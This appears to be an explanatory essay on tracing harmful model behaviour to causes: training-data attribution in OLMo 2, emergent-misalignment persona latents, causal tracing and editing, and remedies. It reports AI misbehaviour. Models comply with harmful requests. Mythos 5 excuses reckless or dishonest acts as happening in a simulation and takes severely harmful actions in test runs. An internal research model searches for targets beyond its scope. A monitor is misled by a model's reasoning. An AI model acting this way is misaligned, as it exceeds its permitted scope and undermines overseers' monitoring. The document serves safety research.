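Here D is the training data, s is the randomness in training, T is the training procedure and W is the resulting weights. The output Y depends on the weights, the prompt x and the sampling noise u. Ablating a head changes the computation f but not the weights. Intervening on D requires retraining, and the new network may differ from the old one in many ways. A component can carry the effect of the data to the output, so "this head caused the answer" and "these training examples caused the answer" can both be true.

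In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri intervened on the training data of OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Before DPO, the model refused requests such as writing a message that spreads false information about a competitor in "no more than 50 words". Afterwards, it often complied. Both versions refused when the request had no word limit or similar formatting instruction.

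To find the training pairs responsible, they took 150 such requests and averaged the difference in activations between the later model's harmful answer and the earlier model's refusal. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they computed the difference in activations between the accepted and rejected answers. They then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the direction of the average. In the top pairs, the accepted answer typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

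Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating the DPO training reduced harmful answers by 63%, without worsening results on tests of mathematics, instruction following and excessive refusal. Swapping the pairs' accepted and rejected labels instead of removing them reduced harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. Twenty other AI models had written the answers in the training data, and leaving out the answers from the four worst models reduced harmful answers by 84%.

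These are real interventions, so they are strong evidence that the data contributed to the behaviour. But the 78% does not mean that the mislabelled pairs were responsible for 78% of it. Swapping a label removes a push towards compliance and adds one towards refusal, so it can overstate the effect, as patching can. Removing the pairs better measures what they contributed on average over the 120 test prompts.

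In this study, reading activations was useful for choosing which data to test. Ranking the full data set cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having another language model judge the pairs. The activation method also gave the largest reduction when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs they tried.

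Anthropic had less success in tracing Mythos 5's behaviour to its training. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the ground that its surroundings were simulated, which was true in those episodes. But this became rarer as training went on, and the company found no single root cause. From a checkpoint midway through training, it trained another version with more tasks that teach limits, such as impossible tasks where only accepting failure earns a reward. This version averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The result supports using these tasks as a remedy, but it doesn't identify the original cause.

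### Features that training strengthens or weakens

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, connected a change in training to particular directions inside the network. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in one field at a time. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model gave suggestions such as robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

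The researchers compared 2.1 million sparse autoencoder latents before and after training and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They steered the model with each of these and found ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most effective one, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers.

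The evidence covers both causal steps, since training on bad advice raised the latent's activity and changing the latent altered the answers. It is less clear how much of the training's effect passed through this latent. The researchers chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less, so steering may have pushed the original model harder than training did.

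OpenAI later looked at the latents whose activity had fallen. Raising one of them, which is most active at the start of the assistant's replies, brought misalignment below 1% in all the badly trained models. But many of the latents that could repair a misaligned model did little to misalign the original model when researchers lowered them. Restoring a latent's activity can therefore be a good remedy even if its loss would not have caused the problem by itself.

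Ordinary training also worked, and it didn't require finding a latent. In the 2025 study, 35 training steps on secure code reduced the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and 35 steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But after longer training, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A general test of misalignment would have missed this difference, so a developer should also test for the fault that started the review.

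The latents may be more valuable as a warning. The "toxic persona" latent became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the usual test still showed no misalignment. The researchers acknowledge that the study was a fairly easy case, because they already knew which behaviour to look for and were comparing models before and after brief training.

### Does locating a cause show where to edit?

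The component that caused a harmful output is not always the right one to repair. In the two-head example, head A was the actual cause, but removing it would not have made the answer safe. Changing the constant in m = 3A + 3B − 2 from −2 to −4 makes the answer safe whichever head is active, although nobody would call the constant the cause. That change could also turn correct "Yes" answers to other prompts into "No".

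In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, recalled correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", to make the correct answer less likely, then restores the original activations at one group of layers to measure how much of the answer's probability returns. The researchers also edited the weights at various layers to insert a false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

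The main editing method succeeded at nearly every layer, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried other methods and goals, including erasing a fact, where the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The main result also held when they located facts by setting activations to zero. They conclude that tracing shows where a network carries information, not where an edit will work best.

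Later work gives further reasons for caution. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing linked a model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The best layers for editing overlapped with those found by tracing but did not match them exactly, so the researchers chose layers by testing edits directly. Even at a good location, edits became much less reliable when the new answer was several tokens long, because the edit was prepared on fully masked text but the text was partly filled in during generation.

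There is also evidence that edits work better when they target the right kind of component. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguished the layers that look up a fact about an athlete from the later components that turn it into an answer. Methods that measured only the effect on the output tended to find the later components, and edits there were often no better than updating the whole network. Edits to the lookup layers carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. The researchers then retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. They could make this comparison on only one task, because on the others the facts came back too easily or hardly at all.

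Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built models in which they knew where the information was. They trained the models on invented people's personal details while allowing those details to change only chosen weights. They then measured whether methods for removing knowledge altered the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a method given the location scored 0.915. The existing method still removed the answers almost as well. After some further training on other people's details, the method given the location leaked the fewest email addresses, but the two methods were equally resistant to leaking phone and licence numbers.

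These studies suggest that editing the right location can make a repair last longer, but that a large effect on the output is not a reliable sign of the right location. The studies mostly concern facts, and an ordinary network may not store a harmful tendency in one place. A developer who wants to edit a component should therefore try edits in several places and compare the results. The developer should test each edit with reworded prompts, other question formats and further training, and check for damage to other abilities that the edit might affect.

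### Choosing among remedies

| Finding | Remedy it supports | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The harm needed access that the system should not have had | Change the environment | The same behaviour wherever access exists |
| A missing fact or rule changed the choice | Add a warning | Cases where the model has the information and acts anyway |
| Certain training data made the behaviour more common | Change the data and retrain | Causes elsewhere in the data, and new side effects |
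| Removing a component prevented the harm on many prompts | Suppress the component | Other routes to the same output |

Changing the environment usually comes first, because it can work before anyone knows the cause. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. But isolation does not change the model's tendencies. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so in 31% and 33%, although the company cautions that the simulation is designed to provoke such behaviour.

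Warnings are easy to add, but their effect can fade quickly. When investigators reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% if three turns had passed. It never stopped without a reminder. A single line at the start of a long task is therefore a weak safeguard, and warnings also failed in some of the sessions that ROGUE-AI rebuilt. When a task has become impossible, letting the model end it may work better. The internal research model had searched for new targets after its assigned machine shut down. When new instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every rerun within four turns of finding that the machine was gone.

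A monitor that watches for harmful actions can stop a model that ignores warnings, but the model's reasoning may also mislead the monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it treated a claim in the model's reasoning, that everything was simulated, as true. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. For the internal research model, however, the monitor relied on the reasoning to recognise the harm, so removing reasoning everywhere would cause other harm to be missed.

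Retraining is the more natural remedy when the behaviour appears in many settings, and it doesn't always require a known cause. Suppressing a component is harder to justify as a permanent repair because tracing is a poor predictor of where edits work. Suppression could still be a useful stopgap while a developer prepares new training data, if the altered network passes the same safety and ability tests as any other new version.
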